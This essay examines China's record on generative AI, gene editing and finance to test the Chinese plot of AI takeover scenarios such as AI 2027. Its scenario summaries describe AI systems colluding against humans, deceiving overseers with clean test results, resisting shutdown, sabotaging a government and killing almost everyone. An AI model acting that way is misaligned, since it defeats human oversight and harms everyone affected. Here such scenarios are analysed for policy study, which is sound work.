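# What China's Technology Decisions Show About Its Appetite for Risk, and What They Imply for a State-Led AGI Programme

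## What AI takeover scenarios assume about China, and what counts as evidence

An AI takeover scenario is a written account of how people might lose control of the future to artificial intelligence. In the best-known scenarios, the danger is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. These scenarios also tend to include a race in which an American company is ahead, a Chinese programme is some months behind, and neither will stop to find out whether its AI is safe because stopping would let the other gain ground. The Chinese programme is usually state-led, which means the government owns it, directs it, or has formed it by merging private laboratories.

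How careful a state-led Chinese AGI programme would be also matters for American policy, because a common objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would carry on regardless. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's restrictions on chip sales to China partly to a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. For anyone who holds that belief, a reckless Chinese programme is a reason to hurry, while a cautious one is a reason to negotiate, or at least to worry less about the months that a safety test takes.

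Nobody has seen a Chinese state-led AGI programme at work, so we can't directly observe whether one would be more or less cautious than AI takeover scenarios assume. But we can look at how the Chinese state has handled other technologies that promised a lot and could do serious harm, including generative AI, human embryo editing and nuclear power. Observers disagree about whether that record shows a cautious state, a careless one, or one whose caution varies with circumstances. To test the scenarios against the record, we first need to set out what they have China do.

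### The Chinese plot of *AI 2027*

The fullest version is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group behind it, the AI Futures Project. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox of the podcast 80,000 Hours say that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance. The story centres on two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China.

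In the AI 2027 scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power in the middle of 2026. American export controls keep it short of good chips, and its leading AI company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain. The General Secretary of the Communist Party distrusts software companies and would rather build up manufacturing. But hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the AI race, so he commits to the push he had tried to avoid and begins to nationalise AI research. Companies at first share only ideas, but by the end of the year they also share model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a trained model. The best researchers gradually merge into a collective under DeepCent, and the state sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre that takes more than 80% of the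 country's new AI chips.

In February 2027 China's leadership orders its intelligence services to steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest system. They succeed, but the United States detects the theft and retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage to the well-defended Chinese site. DeepCent rushes to use Agent-2 in its own research, but by August that research is still moving at only half OpenBrain's pace. Chinese officials discuss a second theft and action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made. They also sound out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. In October, after a leak reveals that OpenBrain's Agent-4 may be misaligned, China joins European and other governments in demanding a pause.

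The story then splits on whether an American committee of company executives and officials votes to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, it votes 6–4 to do so. By November, China is three months behind and desperate for a mutual slowdown. The General Secretary fears that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers' arguments about misalignment have left him "genuinely scared". He offers unprecedented concessions for a pause treaty, but the President refuses because America is winning. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and in 2028 it and the American system agree to support each other against the humans. A peace deal follows in 2029, based on a successor that the two AIs design together, and in 2030 that successor kills almost everyone.

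In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and loses its lead, but makes up for it with computing power that the President has transferred from rival American firms. In December 2027 China wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. They reach no agreement because neither government wants to be seen giving in or trusts the means of checking on the other.

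DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same fault, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. In January 2028 the Party leadership "succumbs to wishful thinking" and orders the company to adopt one of the many alignment methods whose inventors promise that it will barely reduce performance. By June American diplomats are telling Chinese diplomats that the resulting system, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and that they could prove it with access to the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run American-designed tests on their own machines, but they have older AI models build and run the tests, which find nothing wrong. In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China to the American AI in exchange for a share of the resources of space. Around 2030 the Party's AI systems sabotage its attempt to put down protests,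 and the government falls.

Seven Chinese decisions carry this plot:

| Date in the scenario | What the leadership decides | What the decision takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026, both endings | To nationalise AI research and concentrate it under DeepCent | Fear of a rival overcomes the leadership's distrust of the industry |
| February 2027, both endings | To steal Agent-2 and put it to work at once | Speed is worth both American retaliation and the hazards of a foreign model |
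| August to November 2027, race ending | To seek a treaty, in the end with large concessions | Beijing would slow down if Washington did |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | To carry on when talk of a mutual slowdown fails | Beijing will not slow down alone |
| January 2028, slowdown ending | To order a cheap alignment method despite suspicions about the model | Under pressure, leaders believe the most convenient expert |
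| 2028, both endings | To bring AI into the military and into economic zones free of the usual red tape | Rivalry outweighs doubts about handing over control |
| June 2028, slowdown ending | To refuse outside access to the weights and rely on tests that its own AI runs | Secrecy comes before verification |

In AI 2027, China's leaders see the danger. They want a mutual slowdown in both endings, but they never slow down alone. In one ending, Washington rejects the mutual slowdown. The scenario therefore assumes that a leadership that fears a technology will still push it forward while a rival is ahead, and will accept a weak safety argument to do so. That assumption is narrower than "China will be reckless" and easier to test. According to a footnote, American sabotage and the precautions against it slow DeepCent by about a quarter, and having everything in one place leads the Chinese to add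 internal checks and failsafes. Those precautions guard against Americans, though, and would do little about a misaligned DeepCent-2.

The scenario has research supplements on timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals, security and computing power, but none is about how Chinese leaders weigh risk. The seven decisions therefore rest on wargames, comments from outside experts and the authors' judgement. This is a reasonable way to write a scenario, but it provides little evidence for a forecast about a particular government.

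### Whether the authors have changed their minds

The Chinese plot of *AI 2027* has not changed. The passage on nationalisation reads the same on the scenario's website today as in the copy that Manuel, a reader, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, and the dated notes since added to the site concern when AGI will arrive. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had forecast. They assessed only 2025, before the Chinese plot begins. The AI Futures Project has since published one post specifically about China, which forecasts the country's progress in chipmaking equipment.

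The date *AI 2027* gives for the first Chinese decision has passed. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey of developments up to May 2026, describes a state that directs investment, channels money through state-owned firms and encourages private companies to cooperate. This arrangement is much looser than the merged national collective that begins to form in mid-2026 in *AI 2027*. The difference is weak evidence against the scenario as a whole, because AI progress has also been slower than the scenario assumed, and China's leaders might change their minds later.

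The AI Futures Project has published two more scenarios that include a Chinese state. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, gives America three strong AI companies instead of one and has Agent-4 resist being shut down. Its China behaves much as before, and in places more rashly. The leadership again orders the theft of Agent-2, which DeepCent fine-tunes into a model called Deep-1 and allows to largely run the company. When the Chinese also steal Agent-4, with secret help from Agent-4 itself, they give the weights to Deep-1 to learn what it can and tell it to watch for American trickery. The American government then publishes findings that Agent-4 is probably misaligned. Most Chinese experts, whom Deep-1 is quietly steering, are inclined to think Washington shut the system down because it would not serve American dominance. DeepCent still freezes its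 copies of Agent-4 in case of sabotage, but it loses little by doing so because its own model is nearly as capable by then.

The other scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), describes a serious treaty in which the American and Chinese governments agree to hold back superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, until 2040. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes wise choices because the story requires it, but other countries have to behave believably. *AI 2040* treats China's agreement as believable because China shares the United States' worries about disruption and loss of control and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. The scenario also assumes that China would cheat as far as it could, by hiding about 1.5% of its chips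 and using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can manage.

*AI 2040* describes a deal that its authors are not confident will happen. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually give the whole plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and put the chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years at roughly 48%. Those odds cover American politics as much as Chinese. *AI 2040* still portrays Beijing as *AI 2027* does, as a calculating government that would accept a limit binding both sides but would not limit itself alone.

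### What state risk appetite is, and what resembles it

The dispute is over state risk appetite, meaning how much chance of serious harm a government accepts in return for speed, growth, security or prestige. Suppose engineers tell a government that a reactor design carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident. Building the reactor shows that the government will accept at least that much risk for the electricity, while refusing because of the risk shows that its limit is lower. Each decision sets a bound only for the benefit at stake, since a government might take a chance for military parity that it would never take for a better chatbot.

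A technology decision is evidence of the Chinese government's appetite for risk only if the government could have acted otherwise, knew about the danger, and made the choice itself. If any of these conditions fails, behaviour that looks cautious or reckless may be neither.

A lack of capacity can be mistaken for caution or for recklessness. In *AI 2027*, China trains its models slowly because it lacks chips, and an observer who counted large training runs might attribute the slow pace to prudence. When the leadership picks its alignment method in January 2028, DeepCent has even less expertise in aligning AGI than OpenBrain had the previous August, so the choice is bad partly because few people there can recognise a good one.

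A government can also move slowly for reasons other than shortage or safety. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on technology in the new Five-Year Plan, pointed out that China added 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in the latest year, yet the plan remains conservative about changing the electricity system. Fear of blackouts may be part of the reason, but it is also politically hard, even without elections, to lay off miners and lose the companies that pay local taxes. The slow pace does not reflect a judgement about technological danger.

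Ignorance is harder to rule out, because outsiders seldom know what officials had been told. The two late decisions in the slowdown ending show how ignorance differs from appetite for risk. In January 2028 the Chinese side suspects that its model is misaligned and continues anyway, which is risk appetite in the strict sense. In June the leadership has clean test results and a great deal of persuasive evidence, all of it from AI systems that may be deceiving it. It has been careless about its sources, but it does not believe that it is taking a large gamble. Real cases raise the same difficulty. What a state does in the months after it learns that a product is hazardous is much better evidence of its appetite for risk than its decision to approve the product before anyone understood the hazard.

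Officials and scientists sometimes take risks by disobeying Beijing. A provincial official may waive an inspection to meet a growth target, and a scientist may run a forbidden experiment, as He Jiankui did with the gene-edited babies whose birth became public in 2018. Such acts are evidence of Beijing's own appetite for risk only to the extent that the central government knew about them, arranged not to know, or found out and let them stand. *AI 2027* does not address this problem, since it depicts China as a General Secretary, a Party leadership that acts as one, and a single company that follows orders.

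### Who decides in China

In practice, China makes AI policy at several levels. At the top, the Communist Party's General Secretary, Xi Jinping, and its Politburo of about two dozen senior figures set the direction. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* reports that in April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, headed by the premier, turns this direction into national policy. Its 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy named six areas, from scientific research to government, and set concrete targets, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The National People's Congress, the legislature, adopts the Five-Year Plans. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute, expected AI to feature throughout the 2026–2030 plan, from industry and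 energy to education.

Ministries and regulators write and enforce most of the detailed rules. The main regulator for generative AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also regulates the internet. In a separate paper on Chinese AI regulation, the Carnegie Endowment treats these ministries as driving governance decisions, so the balance between growth and control can depend on which of them is responsible for an issue.

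Local governments have their own plans and budgets. The Jamestown Foundation notes that some were running AGI pilot schemes as early as 2020, and the Carnegie Endowment says the central government has recently encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure. State-owned companies make much of the investment. The leading models come largely from private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but these firms' talk of AGI does not prove that Beijing shares the aim. The Jamestown Foundation thinks it does, while Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, described China as following a different approach from America's.

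This spread of authority affects how much any one episode can prove. A State Council order to halt a programme is direct evidence of the central government's appetite for risk. A city's subsidy for an untested product is evidence mostly about the city, unless the central government set the targets that made the subsidy attractive. A private laboratory's safety testing, or lack of it, is evidence about the state only to the extent that the state requires testing, checks it or ignores its absence.

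### Why conduct, and compared with whom

Official speeches are weaker evidence than decisions, though they are plentiful and easier to study. Leaders can make them without committing themselves to anything, and they say different things for different purposes. In the same year that the leadership said it wanted to win the advantage in AI, it also promised to create and improve the country's AI laws, as the Carnegie Endowment records. Both statements may be sincere, but they don't show what the leadership would do when winning the advantage conflicts with obeying the safety rules.

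Chinese public discussion is also filtered before outsiders read it. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined what Chinese outlets, video sites, forums and blogs published about the scenario, mainly in the first days after its release. Many accounts covered only the technical forecasts and left out China, DeepCent and the race. Writers or platforms often softened or removed mentions of DeepCent, espionage or betrayal by AI. The coverage is therefore weak evidence of how much Chinese readers worried about a reckless national programme, because it mostly reflects what the platforms allow.

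A call for restraint is far weaker evidence of concern about misalignment when it comes from the side that is behind than when it comes from the side in the lead. In the race ending, the General Secretary's plea for a treaty is probably sincere, but a leader who cared nothing about misalignment would also have made it, because a pause would have stopped America from pulling further ahead.

Conduct is better evidence because it usually involves a sacrifice. When a regulator holds back a product, a company loses revenue, and when a government stops work on a reactor, it goes without the electricity. The greater the sacrifice, the more the act reveals, so DeepCent's decision in Veld's scenario to freeze a stolen model it hardly needed is weak evidence of caution. But published rules and public punishments are easy to find, while hidden accidents and secret military projects are not, so the visible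 record may well make a state look more careful than it is. The allowance in *AI 2040* for a concealed Chinese programme is a guess at how much that record leaves out.

Even a decision that requires China to sacrifice something reveals little about its appetite for risk unless it is compared with other decisions. If China forbids something that nearly every other country forbids too, the ban shows only ordinary caution. If it builds reactors quickly, the pace is informative only when compared with that of other countries at a similar stage of their programmes, with similar designs and a similar need for power. The best comparison is with governments that faced the same technology at about the same time and knew about as much about its dangers. It is also useful to compare the Chinese state before and after an accident, or before and after it caught up with a rival, because much else about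 it stays the same.

In *AI 2027*, the American committee that sees the evidence about Agent-4 splits 6–4, one switched vote away from a tie. In the race ending, the American government carries on with a system its own researchers have warned about, while Beijing asks for a pause. Beijing is more willing to stop than Washington is in the same months, though a reader who followed only the Chinese half of the story would call it reckless for continuing.

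## Three views of how the Chinese state treats technological risk

The Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* understand the danger and continue anyway because a rival is ahead. People who study China's actual leaders disagree about whether they see the danger and whether they would continue despite it. On the cautious-state view, Beijing restrains dangerous technology more readily than the scenarios assume. On the careless-state view, it tolerates technological hazards and hides accidents. On the conditional view, its caution varies with political control, economic need and its position relative to rivals.

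The three views are not always about the same thing. People who call Beijing cautious mostly want to show that it isn't racing to AGI, while those who call it careless are worried about accidents. The conditional view comes from people who study regulation. These differences explain some of the disagreement, but by no means all of it.

### The case that Beijing is cautious

The fullest statement of the cautious-state view is an essay that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke published in The Wire China in 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Loke is an independent researcher who studies Chinese AI. They argue that only American companies are racing to AGI, and that those companies use the threat of a Chinese AGI to justify the race. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and expect today's methods to fall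 short of it. The top leaders have not made it a national target. When Chinese models began to match Western ones in 2024, the government pushed companies to adopt AI through its AI+ Initiative and showed no sign of funding anything like a Manhattan Project.

If they are right, the least plausible of the seven Chinese decisions in *AI 2027* is the first, to nationalise AI research and concentrate it in one place. The later decisions depend on it.

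The argument rests on the apparent absence of a Chinese sprint, which secrecy or a shortage of chips could also explain. Official language has also moved a little. In DigiChina's forum on China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society pointed out that the plan calls for China to "explore" the development of AGI. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, described official signals about AGI as sparse but present. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still concluded in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but they fear that an American sprint could provoke a Chinese one.

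Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also credit Beijing with real steps on AI governance. The State Council began work on a general AI law in mid-2023, and a 2024 Party resolution proposed an oversight system for AI security. In February 2025 leading Chinese scientists and policy experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. These steps are mostly promises and new institutions, and they did not require the government to give anything up. According to a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, the government also put off the general law and chose to amend its existing rules piecemeal.

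Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California who studies how China regulates technology companies, doesn't hold the cautious-state view, but her work offers better evidence for it. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) describes a government that repeatedly regulated first. It issued the world's first comprehensive rules on recommendation algorithms in late 2021, moved against deepfakes soon afterwards, and proposed rules for generative AI five months after ChatGPT appeared. Services that can shape public opinion have to pass a security assessment before launch. Officials also told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms and ordered Apple to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store, and these decisions lost companies business.

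The clearest case of prevention is in finance, and nothing in the AI record supports the cautious-state view quite as well. In 2020 Ant, a payments and lending company that Jack Ma controlled, was about to sell shares at a valuation of $320 billion, more than that of any bank, when regulators stopped the sale. Zhang said in an interview with The Wire China in April 2024 that the central bank had good reasons, though many outsiders saw the decision as an attack on private business. Ant was lending consumers money borrowed from state banks while risking little of its own, and the central bank would have had to rescue it if the loans went bad. The bank had already seen what could happen in scandals at two other private financial groups, and had been tightening the rules since 2018. So a Chinese regulator learned from earlier failures and acted before the next one, accepting a large loss of market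 value.

People have argued for the view more boldly online. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user DMMF asked why everyone assumed that China would build AGI if Western laboratories stopped. One person replied that China might be "a better steward of our global safety" than America, citing Xi Jinping's talk of a common destiny for humanity and Chinese films in which China saves the world. Another participant, who had spent almost a decade in China, called this sour grapes and argued that China's leaders would promise an AGI-filled future if they were close to one.

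This reply deals with the speeches and the films, but not with Ant or the banned chatbots. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a post from another forum debate, raises a different objection that does apply to those cases. It warns against treating China's domestic AI rules as a sign that Beijing would accept limits by treaty. A country can regulate its nuclear power stations carefully and have no intention of giving up nuclear weapons. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on China wanting a treaty, so the warning applies to it as much as to the optimists.

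The cautious-state case also includes little about open weights, which are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke count Beijing's support for open models as a source of goodwill abroad. But nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, and users can remove any safeguards the developer built in. In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute noted that the Chinese and American governments both favour open-source AI despite the safety risks. Beijing has knowingly accepted those risks, though no more so than Washington.

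The main audience for these views is people involved in American policy debates. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and made a long episode about what he found, *Nathan Goes to China*. He complains that about half of American arguments over AI policy end when somebody says "but China", as if it were settled that China will never slow down.

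### The case that Beijing is careless

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley think that how the Chinese state treats technological risk depends on more than its ambition. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, May 2023), published while they were researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, they argue that the danger of an AI accident is greatest in China. They draw on the example of Chernobyl. While the superpowers worried about nuclear war, the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War came from a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and a bungled official response. Drexel and Kelley expect a similar surprise from the AI rivalry.

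They describe four mechanisms, each of which makes the others worse. One is suppressed memory, which they call "disaster amnesia". The Party censors news of accidents and falsifies death tolls, so the public cannot demand reform and the government escapes the pressure to learn. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage. Scandals over toxic toothpaste in 2007 and poisoned infant formula in 2008 led to scapegoating and loud promises of reform, but had little effect on safety. In Ohio, by contrast, legislators were working on new rail safety rules within months of a February 2023 derailment that released toxic chemicals.

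The result is technological optimism. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with 35% of Americans. Kelley later qualified this point in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, saying that optimism does not by itself make China dangerous and that the real worry is what produces it. Drexel said that America is in its *Black Mirror* phase with technology, while China is still in its *Star Trek* phase.

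Optimism in turn supports a loose safety culture. Business owners who rarely answer for mistakes cut corners, and technology executives admire their government's willingness to take risks. Drexel and Kelley quote Kai-Fu Lee, an industry veteran, on AI risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians". National ambition also encourages risk-taking, since China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and countries trying to catch up usually take more risks than those in front. As precedents, Drexel and Kelley cite the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive for instant industrialisation, in which some 30 million people starved, and the rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, when a rocket crashed on a Chinese town.

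Poor crisis management then turns accidents into disasters. Officials who fear for their careers hide bad news from their superiors. In the 1990s at least a million people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many of them were promoted even after the cover-up was known. The government hid the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. It then spent $850 million on a public health system meant to prevent a repeat but, on this view, handled Covid-19 in much the same way.

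Drexel repeated the argument a year later with Caleb Withers in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer on AI and national security. They called the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" perhaps the most underappreciated result of their work. They used "catastrophe" to mean an event that demands the highest level of state response and at first overwhelms it, such as a biological attack or a financial meltdown. They treated human extinction as a separate and more speculative subject. The careless-state view is therefore a theory of accidents, and applying it to an AI takeover extends it.

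Drexel and Kelley anticipated two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more than America does. They replied that much of this regulation exists to keep companies obedient and competitive and to suppress information that threatens the regime. The second is that China is behind and so lacks the most dangerous models. They replied that Chinese companies can steal or copy other people's models and modify them, perhaps losing the safety features in the process.

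Later research partly supports the answer about regulation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) surveys the scholarship and finds that China's binding rules mostly concern content, while catastrophic risk appears in non-binding documents. It also cites a count by the consultancy Concordia AI, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Companies may test without publishing, so the count is a better measure of their openness than of their caution.

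Drexel and Kelley's account of Chinese opinion has held up less well. In 2023 Drexel described Chinese writers on AI safety as somewhat peripheral, and Kelley wondered whether official interest was "all for show". A year later Sheehan (2024) reported in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the subject had risen on Beijing's list of priorities, though it remained tied up with geopolitical competition. By 2025 sixteen Chinese companies had made safety commitments similar to those international companies made at a summit in Seoul, and Xi had warned the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. In June of that year the Carnegie Endowment found that China was talking more concretely about catastrophic risk while continuing to invest heavily. Such statements don't guarantee action, but Xi's warning makes it hard to call concern about AI safety peripheral.

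Drexel has since changed his position slightly. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), he wrote that China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations," was likely the greatest source of catastrophic risk among the channels he considered. He now acknowledges the rules and criticises the habits of the people who are supposed to follow them. This criticism is harder to check, but he may well be right.

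The disasters are real, but Drexel and Kelley chose them for their horror and give no rates. The examples therefore don't show whether China has more accidents per railway journey or per tonne of chemicals than other countries had at the same income level. Some, such as the one-child policy, have little to do with technological hazards. That policy was a political campaign that did what its designers intended, with terrible side effects.

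The amnesia argument also fails to distinguish what the public remembers from what officials remember. Officials at China's central bank remembered earlier financial scandals well enough to stop Ant. But Daniel Koss argues in a Carnegie volume edited by Kardon, Wilson and colleagues (2025) that the Party's quest for historical legitimacy undermines its ability to learn from past mistakes. Perhaps the Party learns more easily from a bank failure than from a failure that embarrasses it.

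The HIV and SARS cases are the most useful for thinking about AGI because they show how harm happened when bad news didn't reach the top. The same could happen under leaders who hated taking risks, since a cautious General Secretary can't halt a programme over a warning that never reaches him. This part of the careless-state view is about whether information reaches the leadership, so it could be true even if the cautious-state view is right about what the leadership wants.

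### He Jiankui as evidence for both

Both views can draw on the same episode. Drexel and Kelley use He Jiankui's gene-edited babies as their example of full-steam-ahead science. They say He expected praise and at first received it, and that the government turned on him only after an international outcry. On the cautious-state view, the births were the result of one man's secret experiment, and the state showed its attitude to risk by imprisoning him.

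Drexel and Kelley also mention the prison term, so the two readings share most of their facts. They differ over which events the state was responsible for. Beijing was responsible for the births only if officials knew, or chose not to know, what He was doing. Beijing certainly chose to punish him, but it did so after worldwide outrage, and a government that cared only about its reputation would have done the same. A supporter of the conditional view could just as easily cite the case as an example of a state that leaves a field alone until something goes publicly wrong.

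### The case that it depends

Singer and Sheehan offer the most developed version of the conditional view. They argue that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, when the leadership began to pay close attention to the technology. When China's leaders feel technologically weak, they loosen the rules and treat technology as an engine of growth. When they feel strong, they reassert political control. The state of the economy pushes in the same direction, because a booming economy can absorb a crackdown and a weak one can't. They divide the record into four eras:

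| Era | How leaders saw China's position in AI | Economy | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Invested heavily and regulated little |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level with America or ahead in key areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% in 2021 | Fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, investigated Didi, wrote rules for algorithms and deepfakes |
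| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the shock of ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softened its draft rules on generative AI |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak; venture capital for AI start-ups down by almost half | Pushed adoption, required labels on AI content, restricted travel by some DeepSeek staff |

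The softening in the third era is the best evidence for this view, because the draft and the final rules appeared only three months apart. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) proposed that developers ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected in public and companies lobbied in private. By July the regulator had dropped or weakened the worst provisions, and the state's economic planning agency was listed second among the signatories, a sign of its new influence. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, captured the reasoning in the title of an analysis of the change, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Officials who believe this can consider it prudent to loosen a safety rule.

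Singer and Sheehan say that 2025 was the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and the economy had moved in opposite directions, which makes the current era hard to predict. Their first era does not quite fit this account. Growth was strong and steady then, yet the state regulated lightly, mainly because it thought China was behind. The technology was also new, and regulators had few rules to apply. The first era suggests that when the two forces conflict, China's position against rivals matters more than growth. But four eras are very few, and two forces can be used to explain almost any policy after the fact.

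In the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, China is months behind and frightened, which is exactly the condition in which Singer and Sheehan would expect Beijing to relax its rules. A larger American lead could therefore make a Chinese programme less careful. Yet in *Promethean Rivalry* Drexel wants America to extend its lead as far as possible, even though he and Kelley had argued that challengers take more risks than incumbents, which implies that a wider gap should lead China to take bigger risks. He could reply that a country far enough behind has nothing very dangerous to take risks with, but that is true only as long as the gap holds and nobody steals the model weights.

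The cycle is also difficult to apply to AGI because "control" in this account mostly means control over speech, data and companies. The rules of the crackdown era required algorithms to spread "positive energy", and the authorities who reportedly took DeepSeek employees' passports were guarding secrets. A government in a controlling phase might look no harder for misaligned AI than one in a permissive phase, although it would have more officials inside the companies.

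Zhang explains the swings by the incentives of the agencies below the leadership. In her book *High Wire* (2024) she calls this the "dynamic pyramid model", with hierarchy, volatility and fragility as its features. Chinese regulators answer to the leaders above them, whereas regulators in a democracy ultimately answer to the public. While the leadership favours an industry, agencies ignore complaints about it, because a strict regulator might seem disloyal. Once the leadership signals displeasure, every agency wants to prove its loyalty and defend its jurisdiction, and they all overreact at once. Courts and legislators rarely stop them, and companies seldom resist. Regulators therefore do "both too little and too much", a pattern she also finds in the pandemic measures and the crackdown on property developers.

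The technology crackdown of 2020–2022 shows the damage overshooting can do. It cost companies more than $1 trillion in market value, and Angela Huyue Zhang concludes in Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…* that it brought few benefits, if any. It also made regulators timid. When the gaming regulator published draft rules in December 2023, partly to show it had achieved something that year, the market reacted so badly that other agencies learned to avoid attention.

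In 2024, Zhang placed AI at the start of this cycle, in the phase where regulators do too little. The state is the industry's policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator, so it has little reason to be strict. She reads the generative AI rules chiefly as a message to investors and officials that Beijing wants the industry to grow, and notes that they don't cover systems that companies develop or use internally. A laboratory could build a very capable model and have no obligations to the regulator under those rules until it offered the model to the public. She warns that this leniency could leave regulation lagging until accidents "and even disasters" follow. She and Drexel agree about the danger, but she expects Beijing's leniency to end, probably abruptly.

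The Five-Year Plan adopted in March 2026 officially endorses this habit as "trigger-based regulation", as Zhang pointed out in DigiChina's forum. Under this approach, the state lets a technology develop and intervenes quickly once concrete risks appear. In practice, she added, the state often waits until the problems are highly visible and politically awkward. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang Linghan, 2026), an article in *China Daily*, describes much the same behaviour with approval. In its account, China's regulators keep pace with a fast-moving technology by stepping in when applications begin to cause tangible social concern.

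Trigger-based regulation is sensible when regulators can learn from the first accident and still have time to act on it. Deepfake fraud harms some people, but regulators can learn from it what to forbid and improve the next version of the rule. They would have no such chance with a misaligned AGI that hid its aims until it couldn't be stopped. A trigger-based regulator could therefore handle many smaller AI hazards competently and still be useless against that one.

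### What each view predicts

None of these authors set out to predict how Beijing would handle every dangerous technology, but their arguments imply fairly definite expectations on four questions. These can be tested against the cases of generative AI, gene editing and nuclear power. Some entries below are inferences, especially those on accidents, which neither Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke nor Singer and Sheehan discuss at any length.

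| Question | If Beijing is cautious | If Beijing is careless | If it depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state check before release? | Yes, and the checks come to cover physical dangers as well as speech | Mainly for threats to the Party | Yes, strictly when it feels strong and lightly when it feels behind |
| Does it prevent harm or punish it? | It prevents harm where it can see it coming | It punishes a few people after exposure and changes little | It waits for a visible harm, then reacts hard |
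| Does it slow what it wants? | Yes, after a serious warning, even at a cost | No, or only for show | Only when the economy and its position against rivals allow |
| Does it disclose accidents? | Enough for regulators and experts to fix the cause | No, and officials also hide them from their superiors | Once concealment costs the leadership more than disclosure |

Everyone in this debate accepts that China checks public chatbots before release, so the existence of these checks is little help in choosing between the views. What regulators test for is better evidence. A test for help with biological weapons would count against the claim that the rules serve only the Party. A test that covered models inside the laboratory would be stronger evidence, because that is where an AGI programme does its work.

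Imprisoning a scientist is also weak evidence, because it is consistent with all three views. To tell them apart, we would need to know what the rules were before the experiment, whether anybody enforced them, and whether the later reforms closed the gaps in the rules or their enforcement, or only made an example of one man.

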